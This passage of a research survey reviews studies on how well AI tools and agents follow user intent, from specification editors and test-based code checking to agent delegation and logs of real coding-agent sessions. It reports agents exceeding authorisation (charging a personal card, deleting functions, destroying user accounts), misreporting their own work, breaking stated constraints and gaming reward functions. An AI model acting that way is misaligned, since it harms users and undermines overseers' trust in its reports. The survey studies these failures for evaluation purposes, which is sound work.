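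One participant began with a 21-word description of a large bedroom with a fireplace and a four-poster bed. After six pictures, the prompt had grown to 160 words and included pastel murals, pop art and light strips under the bedside tables. The researchers interpret this as the participant forming an intent by looking at options, but the participant may instead have settled for what appeared, and the record of choices can't show which happened.

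### A description the user can edit

APE builds its list of requirements from the user's answers, whereas Hegemann and colleagues' ToMigo starts with a complete interpretation and lets the user correct it. The user supplies a short brief and some reference images, and a language model turns them into a graph whose nodes are design decisions. For a book of magic tricks, one node might be a cartoon style with bold outlines and another a bright blue background. The links between nodes represent reasons, for example that the blue suits the cartoon style.

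The researchers based the graph's ten types of decision on 50 people's explanations of what they liked in reference images. Users see each decision as a box. They can edit or delete it, lock it so that the system leaves it alone, or apply only that decision to the existing picture. The system also asks about decisions the user has not mentioned.

Before making any corrections, people in the first study rated how well 280 of these graphs matched their ideas, giving an average of 4.22 out of 5. But pictures generated from the graphs matched those ideas no better than pictures generated directly from the brief and images (3.98 versus 4.02). An accurate description is therefore not enough to improve the result. If the graph helps, it must be because people use it to notice and correct mistakes.

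The second study's analysis covers 31 people who brought a design idea and worked on it for up to 15 minutes, using either ToMigo or a chat with GPT-4.1 in a similar interface. ToMigo users agreed more strongly that the system had helped them work out how to get the best design (3.88 compared with 3.07). The paper reports only this difference as clearly significant, and it might not remain significant after a correction for multiple tests, because the study compared responses to eight statements.

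The interviews suggest more specific benefits. One participant used the boxes to confirm that the system had understood each point, and another locked the colours before working on other details, while a chat user avoided the button for generating a new picture, fearing that everything would change. However, two ToMigo users found the number of boxes overwhelming. A third lacked the time to read them all and found it easier to tell the chat what to change.

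That last group matters for measuring control because a description lets users inspect the system's interpretation, but those who don't read it have no more control than with an ordinary prompt. Evaluators could check whether people read it by putting a deliberate mistake in one box and counting how many notice before generating a picture. They should also test the effects of edits, as with the steps in Liu's spreadsheet system. Neither study measured those effects, and ToMigo depends on an image model to carry out the edit.

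### Tests that rule out wrong programs

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) presents TiCoder, which asks the user to approve examples of what a program should do. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests. TiCoder runs every test on every program, then shows the user the tests that best distinguish between the programs.

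For instance, Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, considers a request to "find the shared elements from two lists". Suppose the model writes three programs, which give these outputs:

| Program | Lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] | Lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| A: returns each shared number once | [2, 3] | [2] |
| B: keeps repeated numbers | [2, 3] | [2, 2] |
| C: returns every number in either list | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [1, 2, 3] |

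TiCoder first shows the user a test in which the first pair of lists should give [2, 3]. The user approves it, which rules out C. In the next test, the second pair should give [2, 2]. The user rejects it, which rules out B and leaves A. In general, approving a test removes every program that fails it, and rejecting a test removes every program that passes it. If the user answers that the case is undefined, TiCoder removes nothing.

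To choose a test, TiCoder scores each one by dividing the number of programs in the smaller group, passing or failing, by the number in the larger. Both tests above score 1/2. A test that splits the programs evenly scores 1, because either answer removes half of them, while a test that every program passes scores 0. This method makes good use of the user's answers, but it can only expose disagreements among the candidate programs. If the user wants the shared numbers in descending order and every program returns them in ascending order, no answer to these tests will reveal the error.

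In the user study, 15 programmers, most of them PhD students, each completed three tasks, using a different assistant for each. In each task, they decided which of five suggested programs, if any, was correct. One assistant showed all five programs. With the other two, the programmers first answered questions about two tests, and the assistant removed the programs that conflicted with their answers.

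| Average | No tests | User approves or rejects tests | User supplies the correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Cognitive load out of 100 | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |

Approving tests significantly improved people's judgements, but supplying outputs did not. Both methods reduced cognitive load. The differences in time could be due to chance. Each person used each assistant only once, so the averages rest on few observations. The researchers also chose tasks for which the tests would catch at least one wrong program, so the benefit may be smaller when a model writes less useful tests.

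One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Everyone who saw a test stating that [1, 2, 4, 6] should give 0 correctly approved it, but half of those who had to supply the output themselves answered 3. As with pictures, recognising the right answer was easier than producing it. However, Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved the test if it had wrongly stated 3. A single mistake of this kind removes every correct program, leaving the user to choose among programs that conflict with what they originally wanted. The researchers therefore recommend letting users skip a test.

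Fakhoury and colleagues also ran TiCoder on standard coding problems with a simulated user that always answered correctly. On one set, GPT-4-32k's first suggestion was right for 67% of problems without TiCoder, 82% after one approval or rejection and 84% after five. The abstract gives an average gain of 46 percentage points for the version in which users supply outputs, but the results for all seven models average about 33. Real users make mistakes, so these figures are an upper limit on what they would get from those models. Current models solve such short problems much more reliably, so there is less to gain.

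The more durable finding is that putting tests in the prompt does not ensure that a program passes them. When the researchers gave GPT-4-32k all of a problem's tests in the prompt and told it to satisfy them, 19% of its programs still failed. A newer model would fail less often, but the tests would still have to be run to guarantee that failing programs are rejected.

### When the specification is wrong

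A system that enforces a specification also enforces any mistakes in it. Booth (2024), in *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment*, reports that experts often write specifications that fail to capture their intent, "even in a trivial setting". This finding comes from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), in which Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to write a reward function, the rule that gives an agent points for its behaviour.

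The agent moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It was supposed to spend as much time as possible not hungry, but could eat only when it was not thirsty. One participant chose these rewards for each step:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The best strategy under these rewards is to drink forever and never eat, even though the ranking looks sensible (having eaten and drunk is best, and lacking both is worst). The agent maximises its total points over time. It can collect 0.3 at every step by standing at the water and drinking, while walking to the food risks making it thirsty on the way.

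Overall, 53% of participants submitted reward functions that failed to encode the task. Most of these participants judged how good each situation was by itself and neglected how the rewards would add up. Their functions often worked in easy cases, which made the errors hard to find. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the functions were valid, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners.

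The 53% figure does not predict how often people will write a bad brief for a language model. A language model given the instruction "keep the agent fed" is unlikely to interpret it as "stand at the water", whereas a reward function is applied exactly as written. The participants were also competing for a bonus and trying to make the agent learn quickly, which gave them a reason to add rewards for drinking. But people probably miss errors in other kinds of specification in the same way. A user who checks a specification against one familiar example can approve it and still get the wrong result in a case they did not consider.

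Widely used specifications can have similar faults. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined simulated robots trained to walk or crawl. Nine of the 67 trained controllers earned over 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and two of the paper's authors judged the movement of all nine unnatural. Two raters are few, but a scripted robot could score about as well by hopping backwards, which is clearly unnatural.

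Expert review doesn't always catch such gaps. Lahiri describes a formal specification for the shared-elements problem that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required every number in the result to appear in both lists and no number to appear twice. But it didn't require the program to return all the shared numbers, so an empty result would always satisfy it.

Lahiri proposes measuring whether a specification is sound, meaning it accepts correct results, and complete, meaning it rejects incorrect ones. To estimate completeness, an evaluator takes known correct results, such as [2, 3], changes them to wrong ones, such as an empty list, and counts how often the specification rejects the wrong ones. The reviewers' "strong" specification accepts the empty list, so it scores lower on completeness. This method finds gaps before anyone writes the program, but it still requires correct results,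 and only the user can say what those are.

A designer can also make the system less literal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward function as evidence of what its author wanted in the situations they had in mind. In a new situation, the agent considers other goals that would explain the same reward function and acts cautiously. This can protect users from their own mistakes, but it gives the system some discretion over instructions the user may have meant literally.

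### Which decisions a specification controls

An agreed specification gives users control over the conditions it contains if the system enforces them. The experiments provide good evidence of enforcement only for code, where a computer can run the tests. With APE and ToMigo, users can inspect and change the requirements, but the image generator may still ignore them. Users therefore have more control over how these systems interpret a request than over what they produce. An evaluator should score the specification against the user's intent and the result against the specification, since a good score on one doesn't imply a good score on the other.

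Stating requirements in advance is most worthwhile when a mistake would be serious or hard to spot afterwards. If a user specifies that a flight must land before noon, a program can check every flight against that condition. Tests by Laban and colleagues also support stating requirements in advance, because models handled a complete request better than the same information given in pieces.

The method works less well for conditions that people discover only by seeing a result. Examples help with these, as when APE users realised that they cared about lighting. But a picture generated to illustrate a question is already a small result, and choosing it is a form of steering. A good system might settle the firm conditions first and leave the rest open until the user has a result to look at. It should also mark which entries came from the user and which are its own guesses, so that a hurried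 user can read the guesses first.

Approval is the best evidence of what a user wants when the user has judged a concrete consequence. For example, a user can say that two particular lists should not give [2, 2], and understand what that means, without reading any code. Approving a page of requirements may show only that they looked reasonable. The same problem arises when an agent asks a user to approve a plan, and the agent may also meet circumstances the plan did not cover.

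## Experiments on delegating tasks to an agent

When an agent meets a situation that its instructions don't cover, it can act, ask the user or do nothing. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) derived a rule for choosing among these options. He responded to the debate between Shneiderman and Maes by proposing systems that combine automated help with direct control.

### When to act, ask or do nothing

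Horvitz developed the rule for LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want an appointment. It could then open the calendar and fill in the details, ask whether the user wanted this, or wait.

Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the action, and let *u* be the value of each possible outcome to the user. The expected values of acting and of doing nothing are

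act = *p* × *u*(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(act, unwanted)

nothing = *p* × *u*(nothing, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(nothing, unwanted).

The system should choose whichever is higher. Let *B* be what the user gains if the system takes a wanted action instead of doing nothing, and *L* what the user loses if it takes an unwanted one. Acting is better when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, which is the case when

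*p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*).

If a right action scores 1, a wrong one scores −4 and doing nothing scores 0, the system should act only if it is more than 80% confident.

Asking the user is a third option. If the user answers correctly and the system does as they say, the user gets every wanted action and no unwanted ones, but the question subtracts *c* from the value whether or not the action was wanted. Compared with doing nothing, asking is worth *p* × *B* − *c*, so it is better when *p* is above *c*/*B*. Asking is better than acting when *p* is below 1 − *c*/*L*. With *c* = 0.1, asking is the best choice between 10% and 97.5% confidence.

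| Confidence that the user wants the action | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | −0.05 | −3.75 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.40 | −1.50 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The range in which asking is the best option depends heavily on the penalties assigned to questions and mistakes. Opening a calendar by mistake is a small nuisance, and if its penalty is only 0.2, the system should stop asking and start acting at 50% confidence. If the user is so busy that a question has a penalty of 0.8 and a mistake still has a penalty of 4, asking is never the best option. LookOut came with default values, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. It could also do less when unsure, such as showing the user the whole week if it could not work out the day of a meeting.

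The rule depends on how bad a mistake would be, which only the user knows, since the same wrong flight may be a minor annoyance to one traveller and a disaster to another. It also requires an accurate estimate of the probability that the agent is right. An agent that is 98% confident but right only 80% of the time will act without asking, which yields an average value of 0, whereas asking would have yielded 0.7. Small risks also add up over a long task. An agent that makes 20 independent decisions without asking, each with a 97.5% chance of being right, will get all of them right only about 60% of the time.

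Even with the right costs and probabilities, the rule does not determine what the agent has permission to do. Long and Chilton argue that the choice between acting and asking should depend on authorisation as well as uncertainty. In their example of the expired company account, the agent might be 99% sure that the traveller would accept a charge to the personal card. With the values above, an agent following the rule would make the charge. A designer could assign a higher cost to an unwanted charge, but a sufficiently confident agent would still go ahead. Requiring permission would prevent the charge until the user allowed it, however confident the agent was. Users can also limit a permission, for example to flights under $400 or to a single use of the card.

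### A coding copilot and a coding agent

The closest direct comparison of steering and delegation is a programming study, *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), which compared GitHub Copilot with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Copilot suggests code and answers questions in a chat, while the programmer decides which code to use and usually runs it. OpenHands takes a description of the task, then edits files, runs the code and corrects errors before reporting back.

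The participants were 20 students who used Copilot at least once a week and had never used a coding agent. Most had at least three years of professional programming experience. Each spent 40 minutes with each tool, in random order, working on two different tasks of the same type. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three types:

- **Collecting and analysing data**, such as listing at least 50 home sales in Pearl City, Hawaii, and finding which of two houses had sold for more.
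- **Adding a feature**, such as a dark mode for matplotlib, a package for drawing charts.
- **Fixing a bug**, such as a file reader that rejected commands in lower case.

For the data and bug-fixing tasks, the researchers picked problems that OpenHands had not fully solved on its own, which left participants something to contribute. Participants could choose among several models in Copilot's chat, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, while OpenHands always used Claude Sonnet 3.7.

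| | Copilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved correctly | 25% | 60% |
| User's time on correctly solved tasks | 25.1 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| Total time, including the agent's work | 25.1 minutes | 27.9 minutes |

The difference in correct solutions is large and statistically significant (p = 0.02), but it reflects only about 5 people succeeding with Copilot and 12 with OpenHands. The comparison of times is weaker because it covers only correct solutions, so the Copilot average rests on very few people. Nobody solved either data task with Copilot, so the two averages also cover different mixtures of tasks. The researchers counted the whole session as the user's time with Copilot. With OpenHands, they counted only the time from when the agent stopped until it resumed work after the user's next message, which left out any time spent watching it work. One participant described "just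 kind of sitting there", so OpenHands saved half of the user's time only if the user had something else to do.

Participants reported less mental effort with OpenHands and agreed that it let them accomplish new tasks. However, 55% said they understood Copilot's output better. This result could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and it reflects only self-reported understanding. A stronger test would have been to ask participants which files had changed and why, then compare their answers with the record. Satisfaction did not clearly differ between the two tools, and participants leaned towards continuing with Copilot despite solving fewer tasks with it.

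The recordings help explain both the savings and the loss of understanding. With Copilot, people spent a long time installing the right packages, which OpenHands did by itself. Few users care how that happens, so they lose little control by delegating it. But OpenHands also made decisions that participants did care about. One asked whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and another had not expected it to create ten files. A test of whether the code works could miss such side effects.

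The study does not cleanly isolate delegation, because Copilot's chat also had an agent mode that chose which files to change and proposed commands for the user to approve. Three of the four authors are affiliated with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands. The researchers chose the tasks in advance, so a correct solution was one that met the requirements participants had been given. The study therefore shows little about whether either tool would meet conditions that participants had in mind but did not state.

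### Approving a plan

Users can keep some control over a delegated task by approving a plan before the agent begins. For instance, if someone asks an agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop, the agent may plan to look on Amazon. The request was clear, but the user may know that the charger is officially sold only on Microsoft's own site, and seeing the plan gives them a chance to tell the agent.

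He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, tested this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo. Each person used the agent for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, including exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Some participants, chosen at random, could edit the agent's plan, while the others had to accept it. In a separate random split, some could approve or correct each action before it happened, while the others let the agent carry out the whole plan. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

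| | Agent carries out the plan alone | User approves each action |
|---|---|---|
| User must accept the plan | 54% | 53% |
| User can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

None of these averages differed significantly. The effect of editing depended on the quality of the agent's plan. In the currency task, the agent planned two transactions in one step, but it could perform only one action per step. Nobody who had to accept this plan got a correct result, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it. In the alarm task, the original plan was perfect, and editing reduced the share of correct results from 95% to 75% when the agent then carried out the plan alone.

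Approving actions helped most in the travel task, where the plan was sound but the agent often picked an itinerary that contradicted the request. About 23% of people who could correct each action got the right result, compared with about 5% of those who could not. More than three-quarters of those who could correct actions still got a wrong result, even though they saw every action.

The researchers also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Three of the original plans were good and three were flawed. Depending on the task and group, 75% to 97% of people judged correctly when the original plan was good, but only 3% to 27% did when it was flawed. The results would look much the same if people trusted nearly every plan. Being able to edit the plan did not improve these judgements overall, and it made participants less confident and increased their mental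 effort, time pressure and frustration. One participant mostly kept the original plans because "they looked fine".

Even among the 717 plans that received the highest rating, 235 led to a wrong outcome, usually because the agent filled in a detail incorrectly or failed to produce a valid action. This is another example of the gap between a specification and its enforcement. Newer models would make fewer such errors and would probably write better plans too.

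The experiment may understate how well people would handle plans for their own tasks. Participants were carrying out someone else's request in a simulation, with a bonus of only £0.05 for each high-quality plan and each correct result. To recognise the fault in the currency plan, they also had to remember a technical rule from a tutorial. They couldn't return to the plan once the agent had started, even if an action revealed what was wrong with it. Still, many participants accepted plans that contradicted written instructions in front of them, which weakens the case for treating an approved plan as evidence of the user's intent.

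### Sharing the work

Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Cocoa*, combined planning and carrying out the plan in a document editor for scientific researchers. An agent proposes a list of steps, such as finding papers and then summarising them. The user can assign any step to the agent or to themselves, run the steps one at a time, and correct a result before the next step uses it. For example, if the agent misses an important paper, the user can add it before the agent writes the summary. The user can also change the rest of the plan after seeing the result of an early step.

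In a laboratory study, 16 researchers brought unfinished questions from their own projects. Each worked on one question with Cocoa and another with an ordinary chat that used the same GPT-4o agent and search tools. Participants agreed more strongly that they could easily steer Cocoa towards something helpful (a median of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for chat), and nobody rated Cocoa lower than chat on this measure. With Cocoa, they spent 15.2% of the session correcting the agent's results, compared with 3.1% with chat, and 33.6% just reading them, compared with 54.1%.

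These figures suggest that people will correct an agent's work more often if they can edit it directly instead of describing the correction in a message. It is unclear whether the corrections improved the results, since participants rated the two systems equally useful and no independent judge compared the results. The steering question also measures only how much control participants felt they had. Feng and colleagues conclude that Cocoa improved steering without making the system harder to use, but 16 people are too few to rule out a difference in ease of use.

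Seven of the participants then used Cocoa for a week on their own research. In the laboratory, most had assigned every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly because time was short. During the week, they kept more steps for themselves, especially strategic decisions, writing and work on a project's central idea. One often kept the last step because it concerned what was new about the project, and they did not trust the agent with that. The group was small and had volunteered to continue, but the change suggests that what people delegate in a short experiment may not reflect which decisions they want to keep.

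Participants also used early results to decide what they wanted next. One reran a search to cover their preferred venues, which changed the later steps. Another found that an unexpected set of search terms broadened their view of the problem. Scoring Cocoa against the first version of the plan would have penalised both changes.

### Choosing when to pause

If an agent stops before every action, the user has little reason to delegate. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft prototype that lets users intervene in several ways. In one example, an employee booking a shuttle to work corrects the booking link in the plan, takes over the agent's browser to choose a different seat, and approves the booking before it goes through.

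Magentic-UI can also hand a step to the user. Its developers wanted to interrupt people as little as possible, so they instructed it to ask for help or clarification only after its other components had failed. They chose this instruction through informal use of the system, because they had no data on when it was best to interrupt.

Asking only after failure works for obstacles such as a login page, but not for choices. The agent that charged the traveller's personal card had not failed at anything, so this instruction would have given it no reason to ask. Magentic-UI handles such cases separately by requiring approval for high-stakes actions. This protects the user only if someone has correctly identified which actions are high-stakes for that user. For example, the choice of seat may be essential to someone who has difficulty walking, even if it is trivial to most people.

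*Morae* (2025) describes an agent for blind and low-vision people that pauses when it reaches a choice the user may want to make. These pauses may matter more to people who cannot easily see the options the agent skips. The tested version could only stop or continue, and its users differed in what they wanted. Some steps needed an immediate stop, while the agent could continue through routine ones.

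The researchers therefore propose scoring each step based on the agent's uncertainty and the user's sensitivity to that kind of decision. The agent would pause when the score passed a threshold learned from the user's past use, and would do so more readily at a payment page than when scrolling. This is close to Horvitz's rule, except that the system infers how bad each outcome would be for the user instead of asking. It remains a proposal, and an agent would need some way to learn about decisions the user has never faced.

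### Why users step in

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people each completing 20 tasks with a web agent based on GPT-4o. Ten of the tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, came from an existing test, and the participants chose the other ten. The agent highlighted each action before taking it, and users could let it continue, pause it or take over at any time. On average, users performed 1.6 of the 8.7 steps themselves in a task from the test, and 0.9 of the 7.0 steps in a task they had chosen.

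Participants gave three main reasons for stepping in. Sometimes the agent had made a mistake or was repeating itself. Sometimes it could not handle part of a website, such as a complicated menu or a CAPTCHA. In other cases, it was working properly but going against what the user wanted.

The agent's actions conflicted with what users wanted in two ways. Sometimes the agent ignored a stated condition, such as a $100 price limit for shoes. Other times, users had left out a preference and noticed only when the agent acted against it. For instance, someone might ask for toothpaste without naming a brand, then object when the agent starts to choose one. Participants said they often left out preferences. One cannot tell from the record whether such users had a brand in mind all along.

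As with follow-up messages, an evaluator should sort interventions by what prompted them. Ignoring a price limit is an error by the agent, but showing a choice of toothpaste before buying it helps the user state the missing condition. Huq and colleagues do not report how often each reason occurred, so the study shows that people discover preferences in this way but not how common it is. (Records of everyday coding contain many more cases of users pushing back.)

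The researchers also sorted the participants into four groups by how they intervened: people who rarely stepped in, people who stepped in late and finished the task themselves, people who intervened often, and people who made brief corrections and then handed control back. The researchers chose the number of groups, and with only 20 participants, some groups must be very small. The people who rarely stepped in are the hardest to interpret, because they may have been satisfied or may not have been watching closely enough to notice things they would have objected to.

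### Predicting interventions

Huq and colleagues then trained models to predict when a user would step in, so that the agent could ask at those moments and otherwise continue. They report that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4%, but the untrained versions used for comparison did very badly. The best trained model was right about 85.3% of steps, the same as a rule that never predicts an intervention, because people step in so rarely. It was still better than never asking, since it anticipated about 22% of the interventions, and half of the interventions it predicted took place.

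In a live test, an agent that asked for input at the predicted moments received ratings 36.8% higher on average than the earlier agent. Agreement that the agent saved time rose from 4.05 to 5.25 on a 7-point scale. However, the ratings came from mostly different people, since only 4 of the original 20 returned, joined by 12 newcomers who had never used the earlier agent. The result is encouraging, but a fair comparison would randomly assign people to the two agents and check what each agent bought or booked.

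Past interventions are also a poor guide to what users permit. The researchers excluded people who never stepped in from the training data because there was nothing to predict, but those people may not have agreed to everything the agent did.

### What newer agents would change

These agents ran on models such as GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which are now well behind the best available. Newer agents need less help with broken menus, invalid actions and failed installations. This should increase the time that delegation saves and reduce the benefit of approving each action. The 25% and 60% success rates in the coding study are therefore weak evidence of how often programmers would succeed with current tools.

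Better models are less likely to solve the other problems. A more capable agent still doesn't know which toothpaste a new customer prefers, and it has more ways to work around an obstacle, such as an expired account, without asking. Greater reliability could also make oversight worse. Participants in the study by He and colleagues overlooked most of the flaws when half of the original plans were flawed, and people who see one bad plan in fifty may look even less carefully. None of these studies tested this, and better plans would also contain fewer flaws to catch.

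An experiment could separate these effects by using one current model for every group. The researchers would randomly assign people to steer it turn by turn, approve a plan first, or delegate the task to an agent that pauses at important choices. Each person would bring their own task and privately write down their conditions for the result beforehand. The researchers could score the results against those conditions and count all the time users spent reading, writing and watching. They should also include an unauthorised shortcut, such as paying with a saved card, and record whether the agent asked before using it. They could then ask users what the agent had done and compare the answers with its log.

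## Records of real use

Researchers chose the tasks in most of the experiments described so far, whereas logs of ordinary use record people doing their own work and judging the results by their own standards. Most of the public logs come from programming, where agents save a transcript of each session and developers keep a history of their code. The main difficulty is that nobody wrote down beforehand what the user wanted, so an evaluator has to infer it from how the user reacted.

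### Pushback, interruptions and questions

Evaluators can take four measures of fidelity from a log, and each can change for reasons that have little to do with fidelity.

| Measure | What it counts | What else can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Pushback in messages | Corrections, rejections and reports of failure | The user may have changed their mind |
| Interruptions | Times the user stops the agent while it is working | The user may have enough help already, or be tired of waiting |
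| Output kept | The share of the agent's work that ends up in the finished product | The user may keep work without reading it |
| Clarifying questions | Times the agent stops to ask | The agent may ask about things the user doesn't care about |

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) applied all four to sessions that developers had made public by installing a logging tool from the company Entire. The collection's September 2026 revision contains almost 18,000 sessions with more than 229,000 user messages. A language model used the preceding conversation to classify each message as a correction, a rejection, a failure report or none of these.

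In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users pushed back in their messages in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5%. The agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in only about 3%.

Some of this pushback is clearly the agent's fault. In one session, a user asked for a change to a README file, and the agent began running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. But corrections are defined to include messages from users who change direction partway through, such as "forget that approach, try Y". On 100 test messages, the classifier agreed with the researchers 79% of the time about whether there was any pushback, so the true rate could be several points higher or lower.

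Interruptions can also be a sign that control is working. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last action was to present a finished plan, although this step makes up only 0.1% of its actions. A user who stops the agent at that point is redirecting it before it changes any code. Plans are meant to allow this, but most participants in the laboratory study of plans failed to do it.

### How much of the code survives

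Baumann and colleagues measured the output kept by tracing each line the agent wrote to the user's next commit, which is a saved version of the project. They calculated two rates:

coding efficiency = agent's lines in the commit / all lines the agent wrote

survival rate = agent's lines in the commit / agent's lines remaining when it finished

Suppose an agent writes 120 lines and later replaces 20 of them, leaving 100. If the user commits 72 of those unchanged, the coding efficiency is 72/120 = 60% and the survival rate is 72/100 = 72%. The survival rate depends only on what the user did with the remaining lines, whereas coding efficiency also falls when the agent replaces its own work.

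In SWE-chat, 59.4% of the code agents wrote survived into commits, and the survival rate was 65.4%. People deleted about 30% of what the agents wrote. These figures cover the 48% of sessions that the researchers could clearly match to a commit. Papers that cite the first release, from April 2026, give an efficiency of about 44%. Over the next five months, the number of projects more than tripled and the mix of agents changed, so the difference does not show that agents improved that much.

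Users sometimes delete code that has done its job, such as a temporary script that helped find a bug. The researchers checked 100 deletions and found that 92 were real, meaning the deleted code did not reappear in the commit in any form. Code that users keep can also be flawed. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, a practice known as vibe coding. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's code in these sessions, compared with 55.9% when they wrote some of the code themselves. But a security scanner flagged 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 committed lines in the vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.15 in the jointly written ones.

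Baumann and colleagues say they cannot tell whether users kept more of the code because it was better or because they checked it less carefully. The scanner's results suggest less careful checking, but the sessions may also have involved different kinds of project, and one rule about build settings produced a third of the warnings.

*Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes two measures used at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. "Keep Rate" is the share of an agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals, so it falls when users accept code and later replace it. Cursor also uses a language model to assess the user's next message. It treats a move to the next feature as a strong sign of satisfaction and a pasted error message as a sign of failure.

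Both measures are better for comparing two versions of an agent than for judging a single version. Cursor tests versions side by side on real usage, so users' habits should affect both about equally. But a user who moves on without checking still counts as satisfied.

### High success ratings and frequent corrections

A model judge gave 87.5% of SWE-chat sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. Two of the researchers rated 100 sessions themselves and gave 88 of them at least 50. These ratings are compatible with users' frequent objections to the agents.

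Pushback concerns a single step, while the judge was instructed to weigh the end of the session heavily. An agent can misunderstand four requests, accept four corrections and still finish with code the user wants. The judge's scale was also lenient, since a session could score between 50 and 69 even if a significant part of the work was incomplete and the user had to repeat a correction.

The pushback rate also depends on whether the evaluator counts messages or sessions. Suppose nine sessions have two user messages each and no pushback, while a tenth has 42 messages, 27 of which push back. Then 27 of the 60 messages, or 45%, contain pushback, but only one of the ten sessions does. Real sessions vary in length about this much, so an evaluator should also report the share of sessions with any pushback.

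Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows how much a success rate depends on the standard used. The company analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Among users who seemed to have at least intermediate knowledge of the task, a model classified 91% to 92% of sessions as at least partly successful. Only 28% to 33% met a stricter standard, which required full success and firm evidence of it, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. The stricter figure probably understates success, since people often get what they want without confirming it, but the looser one includes users who got only part of what they wanted.

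Other work with agents also shows people both using and correcting the output. In *Atria Dawn* (2026), participants recalled what happened to the AI's main output in 627 tasks. They used 95.9% of these outputs in some form, but 56.5% needed substantial revision. When a task ran into difficulty, people mostly helped by adding context, clarifying what they wanted, diagnosing the problem or changing the method. They took over the work in only 0.7% of cases. These figures rely on memory, and people may forget small corrections.

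### How often users change their goals

SWE-chat offers some evidence on whether users know what they want before they start. Baumann and colleagues sorted sessions by how the user behaved. "Expert nitpickers", the most common type, keep the same goal and correct the details of how the agent pursues it. "Vague requesters" give broad instructions and leave most decisions to the agent. "Mind changers", who redirect the goal partway through, accounted for only 4.6% of vibe-coding sessions and 8.0% of the others.

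This suggests that programmers' overall goals are usually stable, but it doesn't show that they know all their requirements in advance. Someone who wants a settings page throughout the session, but decides after seeing it that it needs a search box, would probably count as a nitpicker. The classification depends on whether the main goal changed, so it doesn't measure how many smaller requirements the user formed along the way.

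The types also describe sessions better than they describe people. On average, about three-quarters of a user's sessions matched that user's most common type. The model that assigned the types agreed with the researchers' labels 69% of the time. A designer who adapted an agent to a user after one session would often adapt it to the wrong behaviour.

### What users object to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined what went wrong in 20,574 sessions, which a pushback rate does not show. About 14,800 of the sessions came from developers who had published their chat histories with a tool called SpecStory. The rest came from the first release of SWE-chat, so the study is not independent of the SWE-chat study.

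GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole and listed episodes in which the agent had departed from what the developer asked for or meant. Each episode had to include quotations from the conversation and some sign that the developer objected. In a second pass, the model checked whether the quotations supported the claim, which reduced the 29,896 candidates to 16,118 episodes.

The discarded candidates show how a model can go wrong when it judges fidelity on a user's behalf. In about 42% of them, the model mostly objected to something the developer had not complained about, such as an extra change. The others depended on things missing from the log, such as actions the agent might have taken outside the chat.

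Two people then checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine. A separate check of 30 sessions suggested that the method missed few visible episodes. The labels are less certain, since GPT-5.4 matched the experts' labels for the kind of problem 84% of the time, but for its cause only 72%.

The table gives the share of episodes with each kind of problem. Some episodes have more than one.

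| Problem | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Reported its own work inaccurately | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
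| Ran a command incorrectly | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Broken constraints are the clearest failures of fidelity, because the developer had already stated the condition. In one case, a developer wanted a small database change to allow one column to be empty, and the agent turned it into a full migration. The category may be slightly too broad, however, because one of the published examples involves a constraint that was serious but not explicit. In that example, an agent's changes destroyed a set of user accounts, and according to its description, the agent should have inferred the constraint once the loss became visible.

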